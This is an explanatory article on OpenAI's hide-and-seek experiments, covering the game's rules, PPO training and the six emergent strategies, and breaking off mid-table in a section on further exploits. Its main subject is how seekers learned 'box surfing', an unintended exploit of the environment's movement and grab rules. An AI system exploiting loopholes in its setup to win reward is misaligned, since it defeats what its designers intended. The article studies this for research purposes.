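# How agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiments came to exploit their simulated physics

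## The game, the agents and the training method

In September 2019 the AI company OpenAI published an experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek against each other almost 500 million times. The agents started out moving at random and then developed six strategies, one after another. In the fifth, the seekers rode around on top of boxes, which the designers had not known the simulation allowed. The work drew attention because the agents learned to use tools without being rewarded for it, and because they also learned to exploit a quirk of the simulation.

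*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) gives the full account of the experiments. Bowen Baker, the lead researcher, told the news site Inverse that the box riding probably surprised the team most. In Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019), Danny Lange of the game-software company Unity was impressed by how quickly the agents had picked up tools. But Wojciech Jaśkowski of the Swiss AI firm Nnaisense saw "no groundbreaking methods" and wondered why anyone should be surprised after AI systems had succeeded at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

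Jaśkowski was right about the methods. OpenAI trained the agents with the same infrastructure and algorithms it had used for its Dota 2 team and its robot hand. The explanation for the box riding therefore has to come from the game, the opponents and the amount of play, not from a new learning algorithm.

### The arena

The game runs in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine, which is a program that uses the forces on a set of bodies to compute where they will be a moment later. According to DeepMind's *Overview* of the software, the company Roboti first developed MuJoCo, and DeepMind acquired it in 2021 and open-sourced it in 2022.

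The designers of hide-and-seek specified the bodies, the forces and a few special rules, and these determine what an agent can do with a box. Unlike chess, the physics engine has no list of legal moves. Nobody works through all the consequences beforehand, so agents may find exploits, which are strategies that depend on a feature of the simulation or rules that the designers did not intend anyone to use.

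Each game, or episode, lasts 240 timesteps and has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. The agents can push the boxes and ramps but not the walls. Because the layout changes every episode, memorizing one good arrangement of boxes doesn't help a hider.

The first 96 timesteps (40% of the episode) are the preparation phase, during which the seekers cannot move but the hiders can run away or rearrange the objects around them. The seekers can move for the remaining 144 timesteps.

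OpenAI also released the code for the game as *Environment generation code for Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. The program starts with an empty environment, adds modules for boxes, ramps and random walls, and then applies "wrappers" that supply the rewards and game mechanics. Grabbing and locking are wrappers, so they are rules OpenAI added on top of the physics. A surprising behavior can therefore come from the physics, from a rule, or from how the two interact.

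### The reward

At every timestep after the preparation phase, each hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if any seeker sees any hider. Each seeker receives the opposite. During preparation, everyone receives zero. An agent that goes too far outside an 18-meter square receives −10, which OpenAI added to keep the agents within a reasonable space.

The reward has no terms for boxes, ramps, walls or exploration. By timestep 96, a hider that built a perfect shelter during preparation has earned the same as one that moved aimlessly. The shelter earns reward only if it later keeps hiders out of the seekers' sight. Apart from the boundary penalty, the reward also does nothing to discourage odd physics. A point counts the same whether a seeker wins it by riding a box or by walking through a door.

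Three features of the rule matter for how agents behave:

- The reward depends on sight. A seeker never has to touch a hider, and a clear view from across the arena is worth as much as one from up close.
- It goes to the team. One exposed hider costs all the hiders a point, and a second exposed hider costs nothing more.
- It arrives timestep by timestep. Quanta Magazine described the seekers' loss as falling due at the end of the round, but in the actual game hiding for 100 of the 144 timesteps and being in view for 44 comes to +56 for each hider. Partial success counts, and training can build on small improvements.

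### What an agent can see and do

Each agent receives a list of the objects and other agents around it instead of camera images. Anything behind the agent or out of its line of sight is masked out. The agent's network processes this list with an attention mechanism, similar to the one in language models, that is unaffected by the order of the objects. Each agent also carries its own memory from one timestep to the next.

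An agent can move by applying a force to its own body and turning itself. It can also grab a nearby object, which binds the two together for as long as the agent keeps the grab switched on, and it can lock an object in place.

The agents move by pushing themselves directly, whatever they are standing on, which later makes box riding possible. A character in an ordinary video game moves by walking, which requires a floor.

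Both teams can lock objects, but only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The hiders usually lock objects first because they have 96 timesteps to themselves. If they lock a box across a doorway, the seekers cannot move it for the rest of the episode unless the hiders unlock it.

### Self-play

An agent chooses its actions using a policy, a neural network that assigns each possible action a probability based on what the agent observes. The agent then picks an action at random according to those probabilities. In the hide-and-seek experiments, all hiders and seekers shared the parameters of one policy network, but each acted on its own observations and memory.

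The agents learned by self-play, playing against copies of the policy being trained. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program learned this way in the early 1990s and came to rival the best human players after more than a million games. Self-play is convenient because the opponent improves along with the learner, so the two are always about equally good.

The task also keeps changing as each side improves. Running away works well for a hider until the seekers learn to chase well, after which it earns less, even though the arena and the reward rules are the same. This sequence of tasks is usually called an autocurriculum, a curriculum that competing agents create for each other. For example, seekers had a use for ramps once there were walls worth climbing, without anyone at OpenAI designing a lesson on ramps.

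Self-play makes progress hard to measure. The seekers lose whatever the hiders gain at each timestep, so if both teams improve equally, the average reward may not change. OpenAI noted this problem and added that measurements of how far objects move are also ambiguous. Researchers have to look at several such statistics and watch the games to find out what the agents have learned.

### How training changes the policy

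OpenAI trained the agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* as a simpler and more robust form of earlier methods. PPO is a policy-gradient method, which means it makes actions more likely if they did better than expected and less likely if they did worse. It repeats a cycle of four steps.

Many copies of the game run in parallel, all using the current policy. The system records each agent's observations and actions, the probability of each action, and the reward that followed.

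**Estimate advantages.** An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than expected. The expectation comes from a second network, the value network, which predicts the total future reward from a given state. Write $V(s_t)$ for its prediction at timestep $t$, $R_t$ for the reward at that timestep, and $\gamma$ for the discount, a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count a little less. The surprise at a single timestep is then

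$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If the reward plus the new prediction exceeds the old prediction, things have gone better than expected. The advantage estimate adds up these surprises over the timesteps that follow, giving the later ones less weight:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the value network's predictions rather than the rewards received. A low $\lambda$ gives estimates that are steadier but inherit the value network's mistakes. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) gave the formula its usual name, generalized advantage estimation, but took the formula itself from earlier work and added a new analysis.

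A hider that pushes a box into a doorway at timestep 80 gets no reward at that moment, because the game is still in the preparation phase. But if hiders have done well in past games when doorways were blocked, $V$ jumps as the box slides into place, $\delta_t$ is positive, and the push gets credit right away. If the value network's training data included no blocked doorways, the network has no basis for predicting a good outcome, and the credit has to propagate back from rewards that begin 17 timesteps later.

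The system adjusts the policy network to make actions with positive advantage more likely in the situations where the agents took them, and actions with negative advantage less likely.

**Clip the change.** An advantage is a noisy estimate from a limited number of games, and the system takes several adjustment steps on the same data. Without a brake these steps can ruin a policy that was working. PPO's brake is in the quantity that it maximizes:

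$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}\left(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\right)\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

The symbols are as follows.

- $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy network, the numbers that training adjusts.
- $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the timesteps in the batch of recorded play.
- $r_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,/\,\pi_{\theta_{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability ratio: the probability that the adjusted policy $\pi_\theta$ gives to the recorded action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, divided by the probability under the policy $\pi_{\theta_{old}}$ that collected the data. It starts at 1.
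- $\hat{A}_t$ is the advantage estimate for that action.
- $\epsilon$ is the clipping parameter, a small number.
- $\operatorname{clip}(x, a, b)$ returns $x$ if it lies between $a$ and $b$, and otherwise whichever of the two is nearer.
- $\min$ takes the smaller of the two products.

If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the old policy gave an action a probability of 10%, a positive advantage makes the objective rise with the action's probability up to 12%, then level off. With a negative advantage, the objective rises as the probability falls, but only down to 8%. Taking the minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way, for instance when a good action's probability has fallen from 10% to 7%. The unclipped product is then smaller than the clipped one, so the objective still pushes the probability back up.

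Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested how much clipping matters on seven simulated robot tasks, also in MuJoCo, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$, the method averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other penalty, it averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random, mainly because of a very bad result on one task. Clipping removes the incentive to move far from the old policy, but the new policy can still end up too far away, according to OpenAI's teaching page *Proximal Policy Optimization*.

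PPO is also an on-policy method, so it learns only from games that the current policy, or a very recent one, has played. The system trains on each batch of play a few times and then discards it. The policy explores only by drawing actions from its own probabilities. If no agent happens to perform some sequence of actions, that sequence has no advantage estimate and training cannot reinforce it. According to the same teaching page, policies usually become less random as training goes on, and may get stuck with a strategy that is good but far from the best available. To counter this, PPO can include an entropy bonus, a small extra term in the objective that is larger when the policy spreads its probability over many actions.

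### A value network that sees through walls

In hide-and-seek, an agent's policy network received only what that agent could see, while the value network received the whole state of the game, including objects and agents hidden behind walls. Giving the value network this extra information is legitimate because only the policy network chooses the agents' actions. The value network is used only during training, to compute advantages.

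Giving the value network the full state helps training credit the right actions. Suppose a hider stands still behind a wall while a seeker it cannot see is about to come around the corner. A value network with only the hider's view would overestimate the hider's future reward. When the seeker appeared, the estimate would fall, and training would attribute the fall to whatever the hider had just done. With the full state, the network can already predict the lower reward, so less of the loss is wrongly attributed to that action.

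The value network receives the full state of the game, but it cannot predict everything that will happen, because it learns its predictions from games the agents have played. Its input can include a ramp behind the wall even if it has not learned how agents can use a ramp.

### The settings

These are the training settings that bear most on when new behaviors appear.

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
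|---|---|---|
| Clipping parameter $\epsilon$ | 0.2 | How far the probability of an action can usefully move before new play comes in |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.01 | The weight of the bonus for staying random |
| Discount $\gamma$ | 0.998 | How much later rewards count |
| Buffer | 320,000 chunks of 10 timesteps | How much recent play training draws on |
| Reuse | At most 4 optimization steps per chunk | How long a piece of play can influence the policy |

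The discount factor, 0.998, is unusually close to 1. As a rule of thumb, rewards more than about $1/(1-\gamma)$ timesteps away have little effect on learning. Here that is 500 timesteps, over twice the length of an episode. For a hider's first action, a reward that arrives when the seekers start moving, 96 timesteps later, still counts at about 83% of its full weight ($0.998^{96} \approx 0.83$). With 0.99, the default in OpenAI's teaching code, it would count at 38%. A value this high suits a game in which the hiders do their most useful work before anyone scores.

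The buffer is small relative to the whole of training. It holds 3.2 million timesteps, or about 13,000 episodes of one agent's experience, while the full run lasts almost 500 million episodes. Data from a lucky discovery is used in at most four optimization steps, mixed with a great deal of ordinary play. The discovery then drops out of the training data unless an agent repeats it.

Baker told Inverse that the whole run finished within five days, which works out to more than a thousand games a second.

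### The six stages

Baker and colleagues divided the run into six stages, one for each new strategy. The episode counts are rounded totals from the start of training.

| Stage | Strategy | Team | Episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running and chasing | Both | Early in training |
| 2 | Fort building | Hiders | 25 million |
| 3 | Ramp use | Seekers | 100 million |
| 4 | Ramp defense | Hiders | 110 million |
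| 5 | Box surfing | Seekers | 380 million |
| 6 | Surf defense | Hiders | 458 million |

The episode counts for these stages are less certain than they look. Baker and colleagues reported the third and fourth stages as intervals, 75 million episodes after fort building and then 10 million more, but elsewhere in the paper they wrote that ramp defense took 132.3 million episodes to reach. Quanta Magazine reported "almost 390 million" episodes for box surfing, while the paper gives 380 million. The count for surf defense comes only from Quanta.

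The gap between the fourth and fifth stages is large however the figures are rounded. It lasted about 270 million episodes, more than twice as long as all the training before it. According to Quanta, at the start of this plateau, a long stretch without a new strategy, the researchers suspected that the agents had run out of things to learn.

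## Running, forts, ramps and ramp defense: the first four stages

The first four strategies appeared within about 110 million episodes, and each one helped the team using it because of something the other team had just started doing. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes them briefly and includes traces of the agents' paths in an appendix.

An example game helps show why each strategy worked. The room and the timings below are invented, but the rules and strategies come from OpenAI's experiments. Two hiders and two seekers start in an arena with two ramps, five boxes and one room that has two doorways. As in every game, at least three of the boxes are elongated, which makes them good for closing gaps.

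### Running and chasing

At first the agents act almost at random. Quanta Magazine compared them to confused toddlers, scurrying forward and then backward. In the example, the hiders wander during the 96-timestep preparation phase. When the seekers start to move, one hider happens to be behind the room and the other is standing in the open. Both hiders lose a point at every timestep because the seekers can see one of them.

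The exposed hider can do better than this just by moving in a different direction. If it gets out of view for ten timesteps, each hider gets +1 instead of −1 on each of them, a gain of 20 points. Seekers can improve in equally small steps. Their field of view is a 135-degree cone, so a seeker that turns toward a hider and follows it keeps it in view for longer, and gets +1 instead of −1 for each extra timestep.

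Baker and colleagues place this stage at the start of training but give no episode count. The agents need neither boxes nor ramps for it.

### Forts

Once the seekers chase well, running away becomes a poor way to hide. The seekers have 144 timesteps to search an arena that the hiders can't leave without a penalty, and a hider has to keep a wall between itself and both seekers the whole time. But the hiders also have 96 timesteps when only they can move the boxes.

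The hiders began to use that time after about 25 million episodes. Baker and colleagues describe hiders moving many boxes together, or against existing walls, and locking them in place. In the example, both hiders go to the room, and each drags an elongated box into a doorway and locks it from the inside. The boxes block both entrances, and the seekers cannot move or unlock them. If nothing changes, each hider finishes with +144, the highest possible score.

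Even a half-finished fort can increase the hiders' reward. If the hiders block only one doorway and the seekers lose 15 timesteps going around to the other, each hider gains 30 points. Training can therefore reward blocking one doorway before any hider has learned to block two. This probably helps explain why forts appeared fairly early.

### Ramps

Seekers can't catch hiders in a sealed room by chasing them, and each seeker in the example finishes with a reward of −144. The ramps had been in the arena since the first episode, but seekers had little need for them before the hiders built forts, because they could usually reach the hiders on foot.

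Another 75 million episodes went by before the seekers learned to use them, at about 100 million in total. Here is what a seeker in the example has to do, all after timestep 96:

1. Find a ramp and get close enough to grab it, facing it.
2. Drag it to the room and leave it against the wall with the high end toward the hiders.
3. Let go, walk around to the low end and run up.
4. Drop over the wall into the room.

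Suppose this takes the seeker 60 timesteps. Each hider gains 60 points in that time, then loses 84 because the seeker is in the room, ending on −24 instead of +144. Each seeker ends up 168 points better off without touching the locked boxes.

Seekers can benefit from learning to use ramps even if the hiders still come out ahead on average. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) used a simpler version of hide-and-seek, with a single room in one corner of the arena. When its seeker learned to get into the room with a ramp, the hiders' average reward fell but stayed positive, at about 25 points an episode. That figure does not apply to OpenAI's larger game, but it is consistent with the reward rule, which rewards the hiders for every timestep the seeker spends moving the ramp.

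### Ramp defense

The hiders learned to counter the ramps after only about 10 million more episodes. During preparation, they dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from where they would build their fort, and locked them there. In the example, one hider deals with the ramps while the other closes the doorways. When the seekers start to move, the fort is shut and they can't move either ramp, so the hiders score +144 again.

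Quanta also showed hiders moving the ramps inside their own forts, where the seekers could not reach them. Both methods take time away from building the fort. With two ramps in every game, a lone hider has a lot to do in 96 timesteps.

### How the hiders shared the work

When hiders built a fort, each often brought its own box. According to Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek*, they also passed boxes to one another to block openings faster. Ramp defense made cooperation more valuable. The World Economic Forum's *Clever hide-and-seek AIs learn to use tools and break the rules* (2019) reported that there often wasn't time for both hiders to look for ramps, so one prepared the fort while the other went on "ramp patrol".

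Nobody assigned these roles. The hiders shared one policy network, but a hider next to a ramp fed it different observations than a hider next to a box, and so got different actions out. Baker and colleagues also trained agents with separate parameters, and these went through all six stages too, though they needed more episodes.

The only published measurement of this teamwork comes from much later in training, when hiders locked boxes to stop seekers from riding them. Baker and colleagues found that teams of two locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. They took this as a sign that larger teams divide labor.

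The percentages are fairly weak evidence of divided labor. Two hiders that ignored each other would probably also lock more boxes than one. The gains are also small. If a single hider locks 100 boxes over some number of games, a pair locks 125, or about 63 each, and a trio locks 136, or about 45 each. Perhaps the hiders got in each other's way, or perhaps a single hider could already reach most of the boxes that were easy to lock. The accounts of hiders fetching separate boxes are better evidence than the percentages.

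### Why the seekers took longer than the hiders

The seekers took 75 million episodes to learn to counter forts, while the hiders took only 10 million to learn to counter ramps. Baker and colleagues did not test why, so what follows is interpretation.

One explanation is that using a ramp takes several precise steps. A seeker that drags a ramp most of the way to the fort, or sets it down facing the wrong way, gets the same reward as if it had wandered about. The whole sequence has to work at least once before any reward can reinforce it. Ramp defense requires less precision. Once a hider locks a ramp in place, seekers can't use it on any wall it isn't next to, and dragging it farther away first makes the defense more reliable.

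The hiders also had less to learn. While building forts, they had already learned to grab an object during preparation, drag it somewhere and lock it. To defend against ramps, they had to do the same with the ramps, but in a different place.

The seekers used the same network as the hiders, so in some sense their policy also contained the skill of dragging objects, yet they didn't pick up ramps sooner. This is probably because the skill was tied to the situation in which training had produced it. When OpenAI later tested trained agents on other tasks, it found that they could place objects precisely to build a shelter in hide-and-seek but could not use this skill in other contexts after a small amount of extra training. Moving a ramp toward a fort was a new situation for seekers, whereas hiders that moved ramps before the seekers woke up were doing something close to what they had done before.

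Work on ramp use as a separate task also suggests that the long sequence is the hard part. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) describes a method that trains agents on a gradually changing set of starting positions. For ramp use, training began with the ramp already against the wall and the seeker nearby, so the seeker only had to climb the ramp and drop over the wall, and could learn to haul the ramp later. The choice of an easy start is only indirect evidence of where the difficulty lies, because it doesn't show how long learning takes without one.

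Part of the gap may also have a simpler explanation. The 75 million episodes are counted from when forts first appeared, which may have been before they were hard to get into. If seekers could still walk through gaps in the early forts, a ramp would have gained them little, and the pressure to use ramps would have built up slowly. By contrast, hiders lose a lot of points as soon as a seeker drops into a finished fort.

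The size of the gap is also uncertain. Baker and colleagues put ramp defense at 110 million episodes in their account of the stages, but at 132.3 million for the default model in a separate study of how the scale of training affects progress. They do not explain the difference. The runs may have differed, or the scale study may have used a stricter test of when the stage had arrived. If ramp use came at 100 million episodes in both cases, the higher figure would mean that the hiders took about 32 million episodes to respond instead of 10 million. That is still less than half as long as the seekers took, but the difference is much less striking than a ratio of 7.5 to 1.

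### How the researchers tracked the stages

Since the reward alone doesn't reveal what agents have learned, Baker and colleagues tracked what happened to the boxes and ramps. They plotted eight quantities over the course of training:

| Quantity | Boxes | Ramps |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest that any one of them moved, in meters | During the game and during preparation | During the game and during preparation |
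| How many were locked | At the end of the episode and at the end of preparation | At the end of the episode and at the end of preparation |

When the hiders learned to build forts, they moved and locked boxes much more during preparation. When the seekers learned to use ramps, ramps moved more in the main phase of the game.

The preparation figures are easier to interpret because only hiders can move ramps while the seekers are frozen. After that, either team could have moved them.

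None of these figures capture running and chasing, which involve no objects. They also measure how far something moved but not in which direction, which is the ambiguity that OpenAI noted. A ramp that a seeker drags eight meters toward a fort counts the same as one that it drags eight meters away.

Measuring only the farthest-moving object also gives the same result whether a hider drags both ramps to the edge or drags one there and forgets the other. The forgotten ramp may be enough to get a seeker into the fort. The lock counts help because they include both ramps. But an average of one locked ramp per game could mean one in every game or two in half of the games, so nobody can tell from the averages how often agents used a strategy.

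The curves average three independent training runs, with each run also shown as a dotted line because averaging can make a sudden change look gradual. For example, if hiders in three runs abruptly learned ramp defense at 90, 110 and 130 million episodes, the average would climb in steps over 40 million episodes. Three runs are also too few to estimate well how widely the waiting times vary. A gap of 10 million episodes in one set of runs could easily be 20 million in another.

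None of this casts much doubt on the order of the stages. The researchers also watched the games, and a hider dragging a ramp to the edge of the arena is easy to recognize. The exact episode counts are less reliable, because someone has to decide when an increasingly common behavior counts as a new stage.

### The expected end of the sequence

According to Quanta, none of these four strategies surprised the team. The researchers had predicted hiding, chasing and fort building, and they had put two ramps in every game. Across the four stages, the agents used boxes as barriers, ramps for climbing and locks to keep things in place. These stages are therefore a reasonable baseline of intended play for judging the later exploits.

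The four stages looked complete. Seekers could not climb the boxes without a ramp, and by now hiders had locked the ramps at the edge of the arena, a long way from the fort. Seekers could still walk up a locked ramp, but they could not get into the fort from there. Baker and colleagues originally believed that ramp defense would be the last strategy to emerge in this environment.

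## Box surfing and the defense against it

After about 380 million episodes, seekers began to get around the ramp defense by riding boxes to the hiders' forts. They dragged a box to one of the ramps that the hiders had locked at the edge of the arena, climbed the ramp onto the box, and then rode the box across the floor. OpenAI called this box surfing.

Baker told Quanta Magazine, "We were not expecting that to happen, but it was exciting when it did." In *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's post about the experiment, the team wrote that it "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies.

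### How a seeker surfs

After ramp defense, seekers can climb a ramp only at the edge of the arena, a long way from the fort. Surfing solves this because a seeker can gain height at the ramp and keep it while traveling to the fort. It takes six steps:

1. Find a box that the hiders left unlocked, grab it and drag it to a locked ramp.
2. Leave the box right beside the ramp and let go.
3. Run up the ramp and cross onto the top of the box.
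4. Grab the box again, this time from above.
5. Push toward the fort, with the box moving along underneath.
6. Drop over the wall.

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* includes snapshots of a game with box surfing. A lone hider locks both ramps and shuts itself in with two boxes and an interior wall. The seeker drags a square box next to one of the ramps, climbs the ramp onto the box, surfs to the edge of the fort and drops inside. The agents have no jump action, so the seeker presumably has to carry enough speed up the ramp to land on the box.

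In the example game from the first four stages, the fort used two of the five boxes, which left three free. Suppose a seeker needs 90 of its 144 timesteps to fetch one of them, mount it and ride to the room. Each hider then gains 90 points and loses 54, and finishes on +36 instead of +144. Each seeker ends up 108 points better off than if it had stayed outside. (The 90 timesteps are invented, like the other timings in the example.)

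The seeker may not need to drop into the fort. Quanta Magazine pointed out that surfing lets a seeker look over walls while it moves, and the reward depends only on sight, so a seeker starts scoring as soon as it spots a hider from the top of its box.

### Why the box moves

Surfing depends on how agents move and how they grab things.

An agent in this game is a sphere that moves by applying a horizontal force to itself, which it can do even when it isn't touching the ground. This is a convenient simplification, since agents with legs would first have to learn to walk. On the floor, the movement looks much like walking.

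A grab welds the agent to the object at the distance and angle they had when the grab began. An agent on the floor therefore holds a box out in front of it, while an agent on top of a box holds it underneath. The rules require the object to be close to the agent and in front of it, but they don't restrict what the agent is standing on.

Put these together and the box has to move. Let $F$ be the force that the agent sets on itself, $m$ the agent's mass, $M$ the box's mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ the coefficient of friction with the floor. In a textbook model of friction, once the welded pair is sliding, its acceleration is

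$$a = \frac{F - \mu\,(m + M)\,g}{m + M}.$$

The agent and the box accelerate together as long as $F$ is larger than the friction. If the agent and the box have the same coefficient of friction, the formula is the same for an agent that slides along the floor and drags the box behind it, because the floor supports their combined weight either way. In this simple model, an agent strong enough to drag a box is therefore also strong enough to surf on it.

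A person on a crate can't do this. However hard they pull on the crate, it pulls back on them with an equal and opposite force, and the two forces cancel for the pair as a whole. They might shuffle the crate along in jerks by throwing their weight around, but to drive it steadily across a room they would need to push against something other than the crate, such as the floor or a wall. In hide-and-seek, $F$ has no opposite force acting on the box or the floor, so it works like a small rocket engine attached to the agent.

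The seeker also has to grab the box, because otherwise it would tend to slide or roll off when it pushed itself forward. Holding on keeps it in place and lets it steer by changing the direction of the force as it moves.

### Is it a bug in the physics engine?

Some retellings attribute box surfing to a fault in the physics engine. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their developers, describes the seekers as learning to exploit "a bug in the physics simulator" by surfing. But it also quotes OpenAI's explanation, which attributes surfing to the agents' "actuation mechanism", the way they move themselves. The paper adds "in MuJoCo" in brackets after that phrase, so readers could easily take the mechanism to be a fault of the engine.

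Baker and colleagues, however, wrote that surfing is possible because "the environment allows" agents to move together with a box even when the agents are off the ground. In their closing discussion, they listed surfing among "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" and gave exploiting inaccuracies in the physics simulation as a separate example.

Their description fits the mechanism better. An engine that computed every force and collision perfectly would still move the box, because the seeker would still have a force acting on its body from nowhere and would still be welded to the box. MuJoCo was correctly simulating the setup that the designers had given it. By contrast, a better treatment of collisions should stop agents from forcing a solid object through a solid wall.

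To stop surfing, OpenAI could have switched off an agent's force whenever it wasn't touching the floor or a ramp, or made an agent release any box it was standing on. Either fix would change the game's rules and leave MuJoCo as it is. The second looks safer, because the first would also take away an agent's control while it was dropping over a wall. Replacing MuJoCo with another engine but keeping the same movement and grabbing rules would probably not stop surfing.

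Still, the retelling is fair enough if "simulator" means the whole program, including the rules that OpenAI added. Dharna and colleagues introduced the anecdote as a case of weaknesses in "the simulator's physics setup and implementation", and this weakness is in the setup. Whether to call it a bug is partly a matter of taste. The movement force and the grab each worked as designed, but nobody had anticipated what would happen when an agent used both on top of a box.

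### How long the plateau lasted

The plateau between ramp defense and surfing lasted about 270 million episodes. At 240 timesteps each, that is about 65 billion timesteps of play.

Baker and colleagues did not report how long this took in hours, but in their study of the scale of training, the default model played 132.3 million episodes in 34 hours, or about 3.9 million an hour. At that speed, the plateau would have lasted about 69 hours. The table shows how much this estimate changes with the other published dates for the two strategies. The values in the last three columns are calculated from the published figures.

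| Ramp defense (million episodes) | Surfing (million episodes) | Plateau (million episodes) | Timesteps | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 380 | 270 | 65 billion | 69 |
| 132.3 | 380 | 248 | 59 billion | 64 |
| 110 | "almost 390" | about 280 | 67 billion | 72 |

The figure of 132.3 million comes from the scale study, and "almost 390 million" comes from Quanta Magazine. Whichever dates one uses, no new strategy appeared for about two and a half to three days of play.

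The five days that the whole run took give a rough check. At 500 million games in 120 hours, 270 million would take 65 hours, close to the estimate from the scale study. Benson, in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, reported that around 4,000 games ran in parallel, so each parallel copy would have played about 67,500 games during the plateau. (The article's subheading mistakenly gives 4,000 as the total number of games.)

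If the researchers had stopped training at 330 million episodes, three times as many as the agents needed to learn ramp defense, they would have reported four strategies, all intended. They would have had little reason to suspect that box surfing was possible.

The agents may have kept learning during the plateau. The stages mark only new strategies, so seekers could have become better at searching and hiders quicker at building throughout those 270 million episodes without starting a new stage.

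### Locking every box

The hiders responded by locking the boxes before building their fort. A seeker can still walk up a locked ramp and cross onto a locked box beside it, but it can't move the box. In the game Baker and colleagues use to illustrate this defense, the hiders lock all the ramps and boxes, build a fort from three boxes, and keep the seekers out for the rest of the episode.

The hiders took a long time to learn this defense. Quanta Magazine put surf defense at 458 million episodes, 78 million after the paper's figure for the start of surfing and about 70 million after Quanta's own figure. The hiders had needed only about 10 million episodes to learn to counter ramps, according to the paper's main account. The delay needs explaining because they already knew how to lock objects.

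The amount of work may be one reason. Every game has two ramps but up to nine boxes. A lone hider dealing with all eleven objects has fewer than nine timesteps for each, including travel between them, and it also has to build a fort. If a seeker finds even one box left free, the defense can fail. Surfing may also have still been uncommon for much of that time, so hiders lost few points to it and training gave them little incentive to change. The published data can't separate these explanations, and both could be true.

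Baker and colleagues reported in a footnote that the hiders' reward kept falling even after the hiders discovered the defense. They thought this was probably because teams of one or two hiders often don't have time to lock every box.

The figures on team size give this some support. Compared with single hiders, pairs locked 25% more boxes and trios locked 36% more. Suppose games have six boxes on average, the midpoint between three and nine, whatever the team size. A trio can then lock at most six on average, so a single hider locked at most 4.4 ($6 / 1.36$) and a pair at most 5.5. A single hider therefore left at least 1.6 boxes free in an average game, and a seeker needs only one to surf.

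But a shortage of time doesn't fully explain why the reward kept falling. The preparation phase was just as short at 480 million episodes as at 400 million, so if nothing else had changed, lone hiders would have kept losing at about the same rate, and their reward would have been low but steady. Perhaps seekers were still getting better at finding and riding the boxes that small teams left free, or perhaps hiders were spending so long on locking that they built worse forts. Separate reward curves for teams of one, two and three would help to decide between these explanations, but Baker and colleagues published only the combined curve.

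### How common surfing became

Baker and colleagues reported that surfing appeared at 380 million episodes, but they gave no figure for the share of games in which a seeker surfed, either then or later. The published evidence therefore doesn't show that surfing became dominant as soon as the seekers discovered it.

The closest thing to a measurement of surfing is how far boxes moved. Surfing should increase this distance, since a seeker has to drag a box to the edge of the arena and then ride it back. Baker and colleagues reported only "a slight increase" in box movement during the main phase of the game, while they described the change that came with fort building as "much more".

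A slight increase suggests that surfing did not transform the average game, but it is hard to work out from it what percentage of games included surfing. The statistic records the movement of whichever box moved farthest. As a made-up example, suppose this box travels 12 meters in a game with surfing and 3 meters in a game without. The average would rise from 3 meters to 3.9 if seekers surfed in 10% of games, and to 11.1, a large increase, if they surfed in 90%. But if seekers had already been dragging loose boxes 10 meters a game, surfing in 90% of games would raise the average only from 10 meters to 11.8. A small rise could therefore come from a rare behavior or from a common one that replaced other box movement.

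The reward curves for the three training runs don't settle it either, because reward combines everything that both teams do. The hiders' reward could fall because of more surfing, or because seekers got into unfinished forts more quickly. In the same footnote, the researchers warned that a team can discover a skill without its reward changing. The continued fall after surf defense counts somewhat against a quick takeover. If surfing had reached its full extent soon after 380 million episodes, most of the fall would probably have come before 458 million. But averaging the three runs could have made quick switches look gradual.

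There is some evidence in the other direction, because the hiders eventually responded. Training makes a habit that takes effort, like locking spare boxes, more common only if it improves the hiders' results on average. In the example game, a surfing seeker lowers each hider's score by 108 points. Surfing in 1% of games would therefore lower the average score by about one point per episode, which is hard to detect when scores range from −144 to +144. Surfing in half of all games would lower it by 54 points. The rise in the number of locked boxes therefore suggests that surfing became common enough to affect what the hiders learned, though it doesn't show how common it became, or how soon.

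Surfing was also impossible in some games. If there were only three boxes and the hiders locked all of them into the fort, the seekers had nothing to ride, so even a policy that surfed at every opportunity would not have surfed in every game.

OpenAI could have directly measured how quickly box surfing spread. The simulation tracks the position of every body and every active grab, so a program could count the episodes in which a seeker traveled while holding a box beneath it. Plotting that count over the three runs would show whether surfing spread within a few million episodes or gradually over tens of millions.

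## Running off the field, removing ramps and launching from ramps

Box surfing was one of four "surprising behaviors" that OpenAI illustrated at the end of its post. The other three were also exploits, but none became a stage in the sequence, and OpenAI wrote little more than a sentence about each. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reproduced the captions.

| Exploit | Team that gained | What it relied on | Reported response |
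|---|---|---|---|
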